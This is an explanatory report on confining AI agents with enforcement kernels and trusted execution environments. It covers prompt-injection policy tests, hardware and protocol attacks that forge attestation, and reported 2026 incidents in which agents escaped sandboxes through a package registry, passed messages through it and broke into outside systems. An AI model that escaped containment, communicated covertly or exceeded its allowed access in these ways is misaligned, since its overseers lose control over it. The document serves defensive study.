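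Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine. Giving each agent its own would be simple, but each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 on one host. To protect the software that controls the agents, Omega uses a feature of SEV-SNP that divides the virtual machine into privilege levels.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
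| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Holds the measurements in a virtual TPM and sets which memory the lower levels can use |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Checks policy, starts agents, writes logs, and controls storage, network and GPU |
| 2 (lowest) | Agents and the model service | Plans the work and requests actions |

The processor keeps a table of the access each level has to every page of memory. The monitor can change the permissions of the levels below, but an agent at level 2 cannot change its own. Even if an agent took over its whole program, it could not write to the policy checker at level 1.

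All the agents share level 2, so the levels do not separate them from one another. Instead, the platform gives each agent its own address space, as an operating system does for ordinary programs. Agents also have no direct access to the network or storage, so they must send the platform a request for every outside effect. This provides complete mediation in the same way as the single network link in the coding agent's virtual machine.

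Omega's trusted computing base excludes the host but is still large. Bodea and colleagues built the platform on Linux and wrote the orchestrator in Python. Level 0 is small by comparison, but the policy checks run at level 1. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the copy of Linux at level 1 could therefore break the policy without compromising level 0.

An ordinary confidential virtual machine leaves the GPU's memory, including the model's weights and the user's prompts, exposed to the host. To protect this memory, Omega's platform first verifies a signed report of the GPU's identity, firmware and security mode. The platform and the GPU then agree on encryption keys, and the GPU rejects any request that arrives outside the encrypted channel.

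An agent's behavior depends on its code, its model and any adapter its provider may use, which is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a general model for one job. Omega measures all three, along with the policy, so a user can verify which combination produced an answer. Hashing everything for each request would be slow, since attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega therefore saves those measurements and adds only the input, the user's policy and the result for each request, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

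The exchange works like the laptop example. The user sends a nonce, and the processor signs a report containing the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a newly generated public key. If the report is acceptable, the user and Omega use that key to establish a shared secret, and the user encrypts later requests with the secret. Because the signed report includes the key's hash, an attacker in the middle can't substitute another key.

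Bodea and colleagues checked a mathematical model of this protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. Tamarin proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega system used the required components to compute the result, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes the hardware's own reports are sound, and covers the protocol but not Omega's code.

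A policy can restrict which tools and other agents an agent may contact, which functions it may call, with what arguments and how many times. It can also require the user's approval. The orchestrator checks each message an agent sends to a tool or another agent and returns an error if no rule permits it. It doesn't apply these rules to an agent's requests to the model, because a plan has no outside effect until the agent acts on it.

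The orchestrator logs the agents' actions and its own decisions. The platform encrypts each entry and adds a counter value, so the untrusted storage can't alter an entry or replace the log with an old copy without detection. Users receive the relevant part of the log with each result.

### Omega's test results

The policy test used five kinds of attack, each with 20 user requests and an instruction the attacker had planted in the agent's context. The team wrote a policy for each kind and repeated the test ten times with the model GPT-OSS-120B. The baseline was the same agent without a policy.

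| Attack | Success without policy | Success with policy | Rule that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% | List of permitted recipients or files |
| Repeating an action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% | Limit on the number of calls |
| Reading a forbidden file | 100% | 0% | List of permitted files |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% | No rule permits the tool |
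| Changing the user's task, such as the amount of a payment | 100% | 0% | User must approve the call |

These results show that the checker applied its rules correctly. They are weak evidence that Omega would stop an unfamiliar attack, because the team knew each attack when it wrote the policy, and the tools were simulated. The protection in the last row also works only if the user reads the request before approving it. In the team's example, the user asks for a payment of $125, the planted text instructs the agent to add $1,000, and the rule can't determine which amount is right.

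The planted instructions also disrupted legitimate work. GPT-OSS-120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in a clean context, 71.2% in a poisoned one, and 81% in a poisoned one with the policy on. The policy helped because the agent sometimes recovered after an error message. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Bodea and colleagues do not report results with the policy on in a clean context, so the test does not measure how much ordinary work the policy would block.

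Performance tests compared Omega with three setups that give each agent its own container, ordinary virtual machine or confidential virtual machine. A container is a lighter form of isolation in which programs share one operating system. The agents worked on tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites.

| Measure | Against containers | Against ordinary virtual machines | Against confidential virtual machines |
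|---|---|---|---|
| Time per step of a task | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5% to 20% shorter |
| Time to start an agent | 3.3 times as long | 65.2 times faster | 181.2 times faster |
| Peak memory for idle agents | 1.54 GiB more | Lower by a factor of 5.66 | Lower by a factor of 10.55 |
| Time to the model's first token | 31.3 ms against 20.4 ms | 31.3 ms against 22.7 ms | 31.3 ms against 31.8 ms |

Checking a request against the policy took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time. Confidential computing on the GPU reduced the model's output speed by less than 3%.

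However, the team ran these tests on a prototype without the privilege levels or the measured startup, so the tests don't show whether the hardware would keep an agent out of the policy checker. The team did measure the time to switch between levels and back, about 0.01 milliseconds, and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

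Omega also excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing, from its threat model. It assumes the hardware works correctly. Once Omega has validated a component, it assumes the component will behave as its measurement implies, and it does not defend against an attacker who compromises it later.

That last assumption may not hold for a model. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as the defense against a model with a hidden backdoor. Attestation does prevent the cloud provider from swapping in a bad model. But if the model's supplier added the backdoor, the hash will still match, because the user asked for that model.

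### Proof-of-Guardrail and the limits of a valid report

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem. A developer offers an agent online and claims that it runs with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages or actions. Users can't inspect the agent because the developer keeps its prompts secret. The paper's method, Proof-of-Guardrail, lets the developer prove the claim without revealing the agent.

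The developer puts an open-source guardrail g inside a wrapper program f, which handles everything that goes into or out of the agent. A TEE loads f and records its hash, m. Only then does f load the private agent, which the TEE doesn't measure. When a user sends a message x and the agent produces a response r, the TEE signs a report that contains m and

d = hash(x, r)

The user computes the expected m from the public code and d from the conversation. If both match and the signature is valid, the wrapper with that guardrail produced that response to that message.

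Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Users can request a proof through the chat. In simulated attacks, the checks caught a modified guardrail in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the report in all 100, and a changed response in all 100. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower than without a TEE. Each report took about 0.1 seconds to create and 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the agent.

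The proof system worked in every test, but one of the guardrails, a content-safety classifier called Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A user could receive a harmful response with a valid proof that the guardrail had examined it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and train or prompt the agent to get past it.

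Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, on a commercial service that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation report covers the wrapper's code but not Llama Guard itself. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that service. The user also has to trust Amazon, whose software creates the enclave and measures the code. Omega, in contrast, treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker.

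An approved hash confirms which policy the machine loaded, but not that the policy is correct. Suppose an Omega policy allows one purchase per task, but its author misspells the purchasing tool's name in the part that counts calls. The count stays at zero, so the agent can make any number of purchases. The user's check of the report will still succeed because the machine loaded exactly that policy. Bicakci makes the same distinction for a model that scores grant proposals, where attestation can show which model and scoring rules an agency used but not that the score was fair.

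A valid report also doesn't show that every action went through the monitor. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, and no executable code. A developer could also run a second copy of the agent elsewhere with no guardrail, and the first copy's reports would not show it.

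The same limit applies to the short-lived credentials that many companies issue to a program after checking its identity. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that such a credential identifies the running process but does not guarantee what the process will do next. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Attestation is All You Need* with "behavioral attestation", in which software on each machine in a cluster records an agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. The verifier compares the evidence with the limits for the agent's task and can suspend the agent. In the tests, the system detected all four types of attack, typically in under a second. But it responds to violations that have already begun, and an agent can leak a small secret in far less than a second.

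Withholding keys from agents does more to force their actions through the monitor. If a company gives the credential for publishing software only to an attested enforcement kernel, a second copy of the coding agent, or one that has escaped its sandbox, can publish only through that kernel. This works only for actions that need a credential. The malicious install script needs none to upload a project file to the attacker's server, so stopping it still depends on the virtual machine having no network route around the kernel.

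## Where does hardware protection fail?

Hardware protection fails mainly against people who control the machine, such as its owner, a technician who can open the case, or an intruder who has taken over the software beneath the virtual machines. Researchers demonstrated such failures on Intel and AMD servers several times between October 2025 and November 2026. A confined agent has none of these powers, so the failures rarely help it break its policy. They matter more to an outside party who relies on a signed report from someone else's machine, because several let a dishonest operator forge the report.

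### The direction of protection

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments to lock out even the machine's operator, as Wilke (2025) notes. An enforcement kernel must instead guard against the workload, and the machine's owner is often the person who set the policy.

Putting only the coding agent in a confidential virtual machine does not hold it to its policy. It may also make the agent harder to supervise, because the owner's tools can no longer read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) supports the policy only if the enforcement kernel is inside one, as in Omega. Even then, something else has to isolate the agent from the kernel.

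What the hardware offers depends on the adversary:

| Adversary | What hardware offers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which runs programs in its virtual machine | Privilege levels and memory isolation, which ordinary processors also have | Flaws in the software that uses these features, and leaks through timing |
| A remote intruder who has taken over the host | Startup checks, encrypted memory and signed reports | Processor and firmware flaws, until the owner installs the fixes |
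| An operator with physical access | Encrypted memory, which defeats simple copying | Attacks that use added hardware, which Intel and AMD do not promise to stop |
| The chip maker | Nothing | The maker supplies the keys and firmware behind every other check |

No hardware feature can close the gap in the last row. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the maker knows each machine's attestation key, or the secret from which the machine derives it, and certifies the key on that basis. A dishonest maker, or someone who has stolen the maker's secrets, could presumably certify a machine that offers no protection.

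### Physical attacks: TEE.fail and DDRop

Two of the recent attacks require someone to install a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The attacker must also control the server's operating system or hypervisor.

The first, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025 and exposed a gap in confidentiality. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can therefore tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out the value without the key.

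In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this gap to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign valid reports for software that ran outside any TEE. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

The attack affects products from three manufacturers:

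- **Intel.** Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6.
- **AMD.** Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 EPYC processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, did not prevent this.
- **NVIDIA.** Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The researchers could present a GPU report from another computer as their own and run AI workloads without protection.

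The damage can also spread beyond the machine under attack. Secret Network, a blockchain system, stored the same master key in the TEE of every computer that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues could obtain the key for the whole network by breaking one of these TEEs. A company that gave all its enforcement kernels the same secret would have the same weakness. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

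DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exposed a different gap, the lack of freshness in encrypted memory. Memory has freshness if each read returns the last value written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker prevents a new entry, the old one remains, and nothing about it looks wrong.

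For an enforcement kernel, stale memory could be as harmful as a bad policy. If an operator removed a server from the list of permitted addresses but the change never reached memory, the kernel would keep allowing that server even though its code had worked correctly. The researchers did not attack an enforcement kernel, but the proofs for seL4 and xv6 would not rule out this failure, because they assume that memory keeps what the processor writes to it.

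DDRop requires one brief visit and about $159 in parts, and the rest of the attack runs in software. It affects Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX (an earlier type of TEE that protects single programs) and AMD SEV-SNP. The most serious results were on TDX:

- The researchers read a victim's confidential virtual machine and then restored its memory, so the victim's attestation status did not change.
- They gave a virtual machine of their own the launch measurement of a legitimate one. It could then pass remote attestation while running any software they liked.

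TDX has an optional, stronger memory mode that would prevent the first result but not the second. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. TEE.fail could only read protected data, though that included the key that signs reports.

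### Software-only attacks: Mior and Skyfall

Two attacks reported in November 2026 need no added hardware, so an intruder could in principle carry them out remotely. Both affect AMD's SEV-SNP, which Omega's prototype uses.

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. Its protection depends on the processor completing this table during startup. *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, shows that the hardware did not guarantee this, so a malicious host could leave critical entries unset while startup appeared to succeed.

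The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes an attack that let the hypervisor read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports that described a harmless one. They tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135, and could not test two earlier generations that they consider potentially affected.

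Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), as well as an attached device such as a graphics card. That is a lot of access for an intruder, but not for the server's owner. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with this access, because AMD's threat model treats both the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted.

Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. The processor is not guaranteed to clear a virtual machine's data from its internal storage, so when a confidential virtual machine fails to start, some of its saved state can remain where the hypervisor can recover it. A team from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although they had changed the test machine to pause while the key was exposed. They think a real attacker could recover the key without that change.

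*SKYFALL* also reports leaks of memory reserved for system management and of decrypted microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. The researchers used Skyfall only to read data, not to change a virtual machine or forge a report.

According to The Hacker News, AMD lists security firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated August 12, 2026. AMD planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Server owners then have to get the update from the manufacturer.

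An outside party cannot install these fixes, but it can reject attestation reports from machines that lack them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a bulletin on an earlier flaw, lists the minimum version number that a report should show for each processor family. A verifier that has not raised its minimum will still accept vulnerable machines.

Mior is part of a series of attacks. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack that could read protected memory and forge reports on AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes this class of flaw to a gap between security requirements and the design of a processor's internal connections, which AMD built for speed. Because the cause is so general, more such flaws seem likely.

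### Connections that reach the wrong machine

A valid report is useful only if it comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Web connections normally use TLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic and checks the server's identity. Attested TLS adds evidence about the software the server runs.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzed these protocols mathematically and found that they did not verify the server's identity. A client could check that it had reached a genuine TEE with the right software, but not whose TEE it was. An attacker could therefore divert the connection to any machine running the same software in a TEE.

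Diversion does little harm unless the attacker can break into the other machine, for example with TEE.fail. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could undermine every attested TLS connection. If a company sent an access token to an enforcement kernel in the cloud, a diversion would deliver the token to the attacker's machine, where the company's policy would no longer control what happens to it.

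*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes diversion from a relay attack. In a relay attack, a dishonest machine forwards the request for evidence to a genuine machine and presents the answer as its own. Researchers found this weakness in production software, and it is cataloged as CVE-2026-33697 with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In July 2026, Sardar expected three more entries, each with a score of 9.1, for another class of attacks whose details were still confidential.

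SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks. It says the affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the fault is in one way of binding attestation to a connection and the hardware root of trust is intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the distinction is sound. Better protocols can fix this flaw without new chips. Still, the most damaging form of diversion depends on a compromised TEE, so hardware failures make the protocol flaw worse.

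Sardar recommends requesting the evidence after the connection is open and binding it to that connection's keys. He knows of no attack on this approach, but work on a formal proof was still under way. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a related design that works with existing programs. TLSLatch keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity and adds evidence specific to the current connection, so both checks should refer to the same machine.

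### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD did not treat TEE.fail as a defect in their products. AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. Intel said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption in current processors.

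A vendor may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access. AMD classed the attack as outside the threat model but released fixes, starting in December 2025, as an extra layer of defense. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is part of the memory encryption itself.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) rejects the manufacturers' position and writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues describe the disagreement as a mismatch between design and use. The manufacturers assume that a server is in a data center whose operator guards it, but many applications use TEEs so that their users don't have to trust the operator.

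The manufacturers stated this limit in their technical documents. But customers who buy a product sold as protecting data "even from the cloud provider" could reasonably assume that it protects against a provider who opens the server. For anyone relying on such a server, the trusted computing base includes the building, its guards and its technicians.

### An honest owner and a dishonest operator

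How much these failures matter depends on whose policy the kernel enforces. If a company runs the coding agent on its own server, under its own rules, it has no reason to attack its own kernel, and the agent cannot install a device in the server. To use Mior or Skyfall, the agent would first have to escape its virtual machine and take over the hypervisor. It would then already be outside the boundary that the kernel guards, so it would have little need for either attack.

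Suppose a hospital lets a contractor's agent process patient records, on the condition that the contractor's server runs an approved enforcement kernel. The kernel stops the agent from sending records elsewhere. The hospital checks an attestation report before it releases any data. If the contractor wants to sell the records, the adversary owns the server.

| Failure | Can a confined agent use it? | Can the contractor use it to deceive the hospital? |
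|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | No, it requires physical access | Yes, by signing a false report with a stolen key |
| DDRop | No, it requires physical access | Yes, on Intel TDX, with a forged launch measurement |
| Mior | Only after taking over the hypervisor and BIOS | Yes, on a vulnerable AMD server |
| Skyfall | Only after taking over the hypervisor | It can expose the records, but the researchers did not forge a report |
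| Relay or diversion | Not without some control of the connection or an endpoint | Yes, if the hospital uses a vulnerable protocol |

A false report can pass all of the verifier's usual checks, so the contractor could run the agent with no kernel. Omega's proof assumes that hardware reports are sound, so it does not rule this out.

The contractor doesn't even have to break the server that it uses for the work. If the hospital accepts a report from any genuine Intel server, a key from any compromised one will do. Suppose there are 100,000 such servers, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone has extracted its key. The chance that at least one stolen key exists is

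1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. If the hospital accepts only 20 specific servers, the chance falls to about 0.02%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a verifier should care which machine signed the report. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors in known, secure locations.

### Proving who owns the machine

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, automates this check. Each processor's attestation evidence includes a number unique to that processor. An organization signs a certificate for the number of each machine it manages, and the verifier compares the number in the evidence with the one in the certificate. A key stolen from another machine doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different number. The organization can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

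In tests on Intel hardware, the check added about 5 milliseconds. A TPM-based alternative takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD provides signing keys that identify a cloud provider.

These schemes depend on trust in the organization that guards the machine. They don't help the hospital if the contractor owns the server, because the certificate would only confirm that ownership. The hospital would do better to require a server at a cloud provider with no interest in the records. The contractor would then need the provider's help or a remotely exploitable flaw to forge a report.

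*Proof-of-Guardrail* already has this separation. Amazon owns the hardware, so a dishonest developer cannot simply open the server.

### Side channels, firmware and supply chains

An agent could exploit some side channels because it already runs programs on the processor. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports one whose targets include web browsers and the operating-system kernel. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in some versions of the TDX module, the Intel firmware that isolates confidential virtual machines. A hostile virtual machine could use this flaw to read the module's memory one bit at a time.

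An agent would need control of its virtual machine's operating system to exploit the TDX flaw. But the flaw lets a workload attack the software that confines it, which is the direction of attack that matters most for agent policy.

A leak cannot by itself make a kernel approve a forbidden action. But if the kernel signs permits, as in Fatmi's design, an agent that learned the signing key through a leak could issue its own permits. Keeping the key in a separate security chip would reduce this risk. Running the kernel on a separate computer would remove the shared processor that many of these leaks depend on.

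The manufacturers also exclude some side channels from their threat models. A host can use a set of techniques called TDXRay to trace memory access patterns in Intel's confidential virtual machines. In *TDXRay*, AMD classifies the techniques as known behavior outside SEV-SNP's threat model and recommends that developers write code whose timing does not depend on secret data. The kernel's author is therefore partly responsible for preventing these leaks.

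Firmware flaws can undermine attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which use it to derive attestation keys. Someone with this secret could make an outdated machine appear up to date, so requiring a recent version number would no longer exclude that machine.

Measured boot also depends on the code that implements the TPM. In August 2026, TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reported problems in that code on AMD systems. Fixes had been available since May, but they protect only computers whose owners have installed them.

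Supply chains give attackers another way to get physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that someone could plant a device like theirs while a server is in transit, or a technician could do so in the data center. The attestation report might not reveal the device, since it covers the processor and its software but not everything attached to the memory. Sakurai's scheme leaves this problem to the organization that buys the server.

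### The cost of stronger memory protection

Chip makers know how to build memory encryption that would resist TEE.fail and Battering RAM, an earlier physical attack. Intel's original SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time, and it also protected against replaying old data. But it supported only about 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel dropped these protections when it expanded SGX to 1 terabyte for servers, according to Chuang and colleagues. Sakurai adds that Intel discontinued the original version partly for performance reasons.

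Large memories are hard to protect because the records needed to check them don't fit inside the processor. As a simplified example, suppose the processor keeps an 8-byte record for every 64-byte block of memory, containing a version number and a code for checking the block's contents. The records for 1 terabyte take up 128 gigabytes, so they have to go in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them with old ones. To prevent that, the processor needs records of the records, and so on, until one level is small enough to keep on the chip.

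If the processor has room for 1 megabyte of records, the two sizes compare as follows:

| Protected memory | Levels of records outside the processor | Space they take up |
|---|---|---|
| 512 megabytes | 2 | 72 megabytes |
| 1 terabyte | 6 | About 146 gigabytes |

In the worst case, one read from the larger memory would require six more reads to check it. Real designs avoid many of these reads by storing recent records on the chip, but the overhead still grows with the size of the protected memory. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

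An enforcement kernel could need far less protected memory than a whole cloud server. A verified kernel of 10,000 lines, with its policy and keys, should fit easily within 512 megabytes. A chip maker could therefore offer stronger protection for a small region and leave the agent and its data in ordinary encrypted memory. Omega would be harder to protect this way, because its policy checker runs on Linux and Python, and all of that code would have to go in the protected region too.

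## Does the kernel hold against an agent that can find its flaws?

It is not yet clear whether a small enforcement kernel would hold against an agent skilled at finding software flaws. In 2026, agents escaped from environments that their operators had considered isolated. The best-documented escape went through a large shared service, so it is only weak evidence about a small kernel that covers every route out. But useful agents tend to need such services, and each one enlarges the trusted computing base.

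### The objection from capable agents

One objection to relying on a kernel is that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts part of this, since it treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base. Every interface the agent can reach must therefore withstand deliberate misuse, just as an operating system must safely handle any call from a hostile program.

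Most software doesn't meet that standard. Operators run it with undiscovered flaws, and this usually works because finding a usable flaw takes a skilled person a long time, and few such people care about any one system. But an agent already runs next to the boundary and can keep looking for flaws for as long as its task lasts. Many copies can also search at once, and if they can communicate, they can all use a flaw that one of them finds.

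The outcome depends on the number of flaws as well as on speed. Suppose a base has n flaws, any one of which would let the agent out. The people who maintain the base find and fix each flaw at an average rate k, and the agents find each one at an average rate a. If all these discoveries are independent, the chance that the maintainers get to every flaw first is

(k / (k + a))ⁿ

| Flaws in the base | Maintainers as fast as the agents | Maintainers ten times as fast |
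|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.007% |

This model is crude. An escape may require several flaws in a row, which makes escape harder, although agents can exploit a flaw until maintainers install the fix. The table still shows why patching alone is a weak answer to the objection. A small verified kernel is a better answer because its developers remove whole classes of flaw before any agent can look for them.

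### Escapes in 2026

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a test in which a cyber-capable model escaped ordinary virtual machines.

The package-registry incident at OpenAI was part of a larger intrusion, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. In internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company asked models with reduced safeguards to exploit flaws in test software. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet through the registry and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The agents used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which argues that earlier benchmarks had suggested models could do this.

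*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed:

- **Complete mediation.** The sandbox blocked direct connections, but the registry could make unauthorized requests for the agents.
- **Secure information flow.** Agents in separate sandboxes could all write to the registry, so they could communicate.
- **Least privilege.** Access that the agents needed only for packages gave them the wider internet.

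OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox beforehand, and it also had warnings of the problem. One internal team noticed an agent using the registry as a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a registry outage in early July did not understand what was happening. They had the registry rebuilt, and by July 8, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuild, agents had regained internet access. OpenAI discovered the full problem after a security alert on July 19, more than seven weeks after the first sighting.

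Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticizes this response and adds that OpenAI rebuilt the machine without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. The agents therefore benefited from both unknown flaws and slow maintenance. Better maintenance might have shortened the incident considerably but would not have removed the unknown flaws. In late September, Green reports, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot. The company was already strengthening its sandboxes by then.

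### Would a small base do better?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that these failures do not show that containment is inherently ineffective. The registry was a large, general-purpose service on the boundary, and the protections did not cover what an agent could use it to do. A small trusted computing base that covered every route, including indirect ones, might have contained the agent.

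The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, put a similar view more bluntly. Ptacek thought that a 2025 model with downloadable weights and suitable software around it could make this kind of escape in most networks. On this view, the incident would surprise only people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Ptacek may be underrating the agents, since they used several previously unknown flaws. But if Ptacek is even partly right, the incident is better evidence of a weak boundary than of an agent that could break a strong one.

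The reply is also too easy to make, because after any escape a defender of the kernel can point to the route the agent used and conclude that the base was incomplete. The claim that a small, complete base would hold is testable only if the operator lists everything in the base beforehand and states what would count as a failure.

This list grows quickly for an agent that does useful work. The coding agent needs packages, so its base includes the download service. A team of agents might also need a shared code repository, a build and test system, and a place to store results. Each of these belongs to the base if it can move data without going through the kernel or act for an agent that lacks permission. A verified kernel of 10,000 lines doesn't help much if the agent can take over a much larger service that has the access the agent wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges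 that complete boundaries are difficult to build and validate, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

Companies also have strong reasons to give agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that giving its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine, though the company would have refused to do so a year earlier. Anthropic believes that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing. It still favors deployment in many cases, because forgoing agents means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a person or a team.

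There may be no comparable trial of a small verified base. The proofs for seL4 and xv6 cover much of what an agent could attack in a kernel, but they depend on assumptions about hardware that an agent might find a way to violate. The adversary in Dobrin and Chmiel's trial did not search for new flaws.

A more convincing trial would give a cyber-capable agent the kernel's source code, several weeks and a real job that requires outside services. The testers would count any effect the policy forbids as a failure, whichever component allowed it. A trial of the kernel alone would be much easier to pass, because it would leave out the kind of service that the agents at OpenAI used to get out.

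### Green on agents that influence each other

In a post he describes as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a problem that would remain even if every sandbox held. At OpenAI, instructions that agents left in the registry changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines the same thing happening through email, Slack or shared documents instead of the registry, and among people's personal agents instead of in OpenAI's training runs. He writes that this would provide "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

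A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Here, it would be text that takes control of an agent and makes the agent send the text on. OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that models will pass on such text, according to Green, who knew of no case outside research.

Such a worm can spread without any agent escaping. Each agent reads a message it is allowed to read and sends one it is allowed to send, so every kernel can work correctly throughout. Isolating each agent, however well, is therefore not enough when agents communicate.

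A kernel could still slow the spread by limiting how many people an agent may write to in a day. It could also treat every message from outside as untrusted and restrict what the agent may do after reading one. That restriction would be more effective, but label creep would soon leave an email assistant able to do very little without approval.

### People inside the base

An agent that can't find a flaw in the kernel might still persuade a person to make an exception. Anyone who can approve an action, edit the policy or sign an update can break the policy as completely as a kernel flaw can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a user can approve a request without understanding it, an administrator can write a policy that permits too much, and a developer can introduce a bug into the monitor.

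Some failures of this kind involve no deception. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real systems. According to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner meant that access was available. The agents didn't have to break a boundary, because the people responsible had left it open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an attack on the code editor Cursor worked only if a developer had already turned off human approval for certain actions.

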